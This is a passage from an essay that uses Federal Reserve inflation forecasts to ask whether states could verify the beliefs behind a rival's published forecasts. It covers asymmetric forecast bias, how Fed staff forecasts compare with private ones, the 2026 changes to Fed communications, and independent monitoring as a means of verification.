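Published forecasts can still mislead people about beliefs. The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were systematically too low from late 1968 until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and systematically too high from then until 1998. Capistrán (2008), in *Bias in Federal Reserve inflation forecasts*, finds that these forecasts look rational if the bank was being cautious, treating errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other. For example, if underestimating inflation is three times as bad for a forecaster as overestimating it by the same amount, the best forecast is the figure that inflation has a 75% chance of staying below.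 Such forecasts will be too high on average even if the beliefs behind them are accurate. An adviser that says 8% might similarly believe 2% and be adding a safety margin, so a biased record alone doesn't prove a skewed belief.

Even with plentiful data, it can be hard to say who forecasts better. *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, by Chudik and Martínez García, compares 318 Fed staff forecasts from 1980 to 2019 with private forecasts from the same months. The average squared error was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for the private forecasters. A simple average of the two did slightly better, at 1.54. The staff were ahead in the earlier years and mostly behind from the early 2000s. The private forecasters made smaller errors when inflation came in far above expectations, while the staff did somewhat better in part of the range where it came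 in below. Each forecast covers a year and about eight appear every year, so the 318 cases are far from independent. Rival states have much less data to judge by, and the errors that matter most to them are in the extremes.

The analogy is also weak because a central bank usually gains when the public understands it, whereas a state may gain from a rival's uncertainty. Geraats argues that market pressure can lead all central banks to publish, because the public suspects the worst of those that don't. A state's silence is weaker evidence of bad intentions, because the state may be hiding its adviser's beliefs only to protect its spies.

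Voluntary disclosure can also shrink while the declared objective stays the same. The Federal Reserve had moved toward openness for decades (ABC News, *A quieter Federal Reserve could mean volatile markets, higher rates*, 2026). *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Fed's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, declined to submit a projection of future interest rates, leaving 18 projections from 19 policymakers, and began a review of the bank's communications. The Fed still published policymakers' economic projections in September (Federal Reserve, 2026). In his October opening statement, Warsh restated the goal of 2% inflation but gave no figure for future inflation or interest rates (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). A treaty that relied on access to beliefs would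 have to require that access.

Geraats points out that nobody can observe a central bank's preferences directly, but that outsiders could in principle verify its forecasts. An independent agency could produce the forecasts, or a monitor could attend every policy meeting and publish the reasons for any adjustment, though few general staffs would let a rival's monitor attend their meetings.
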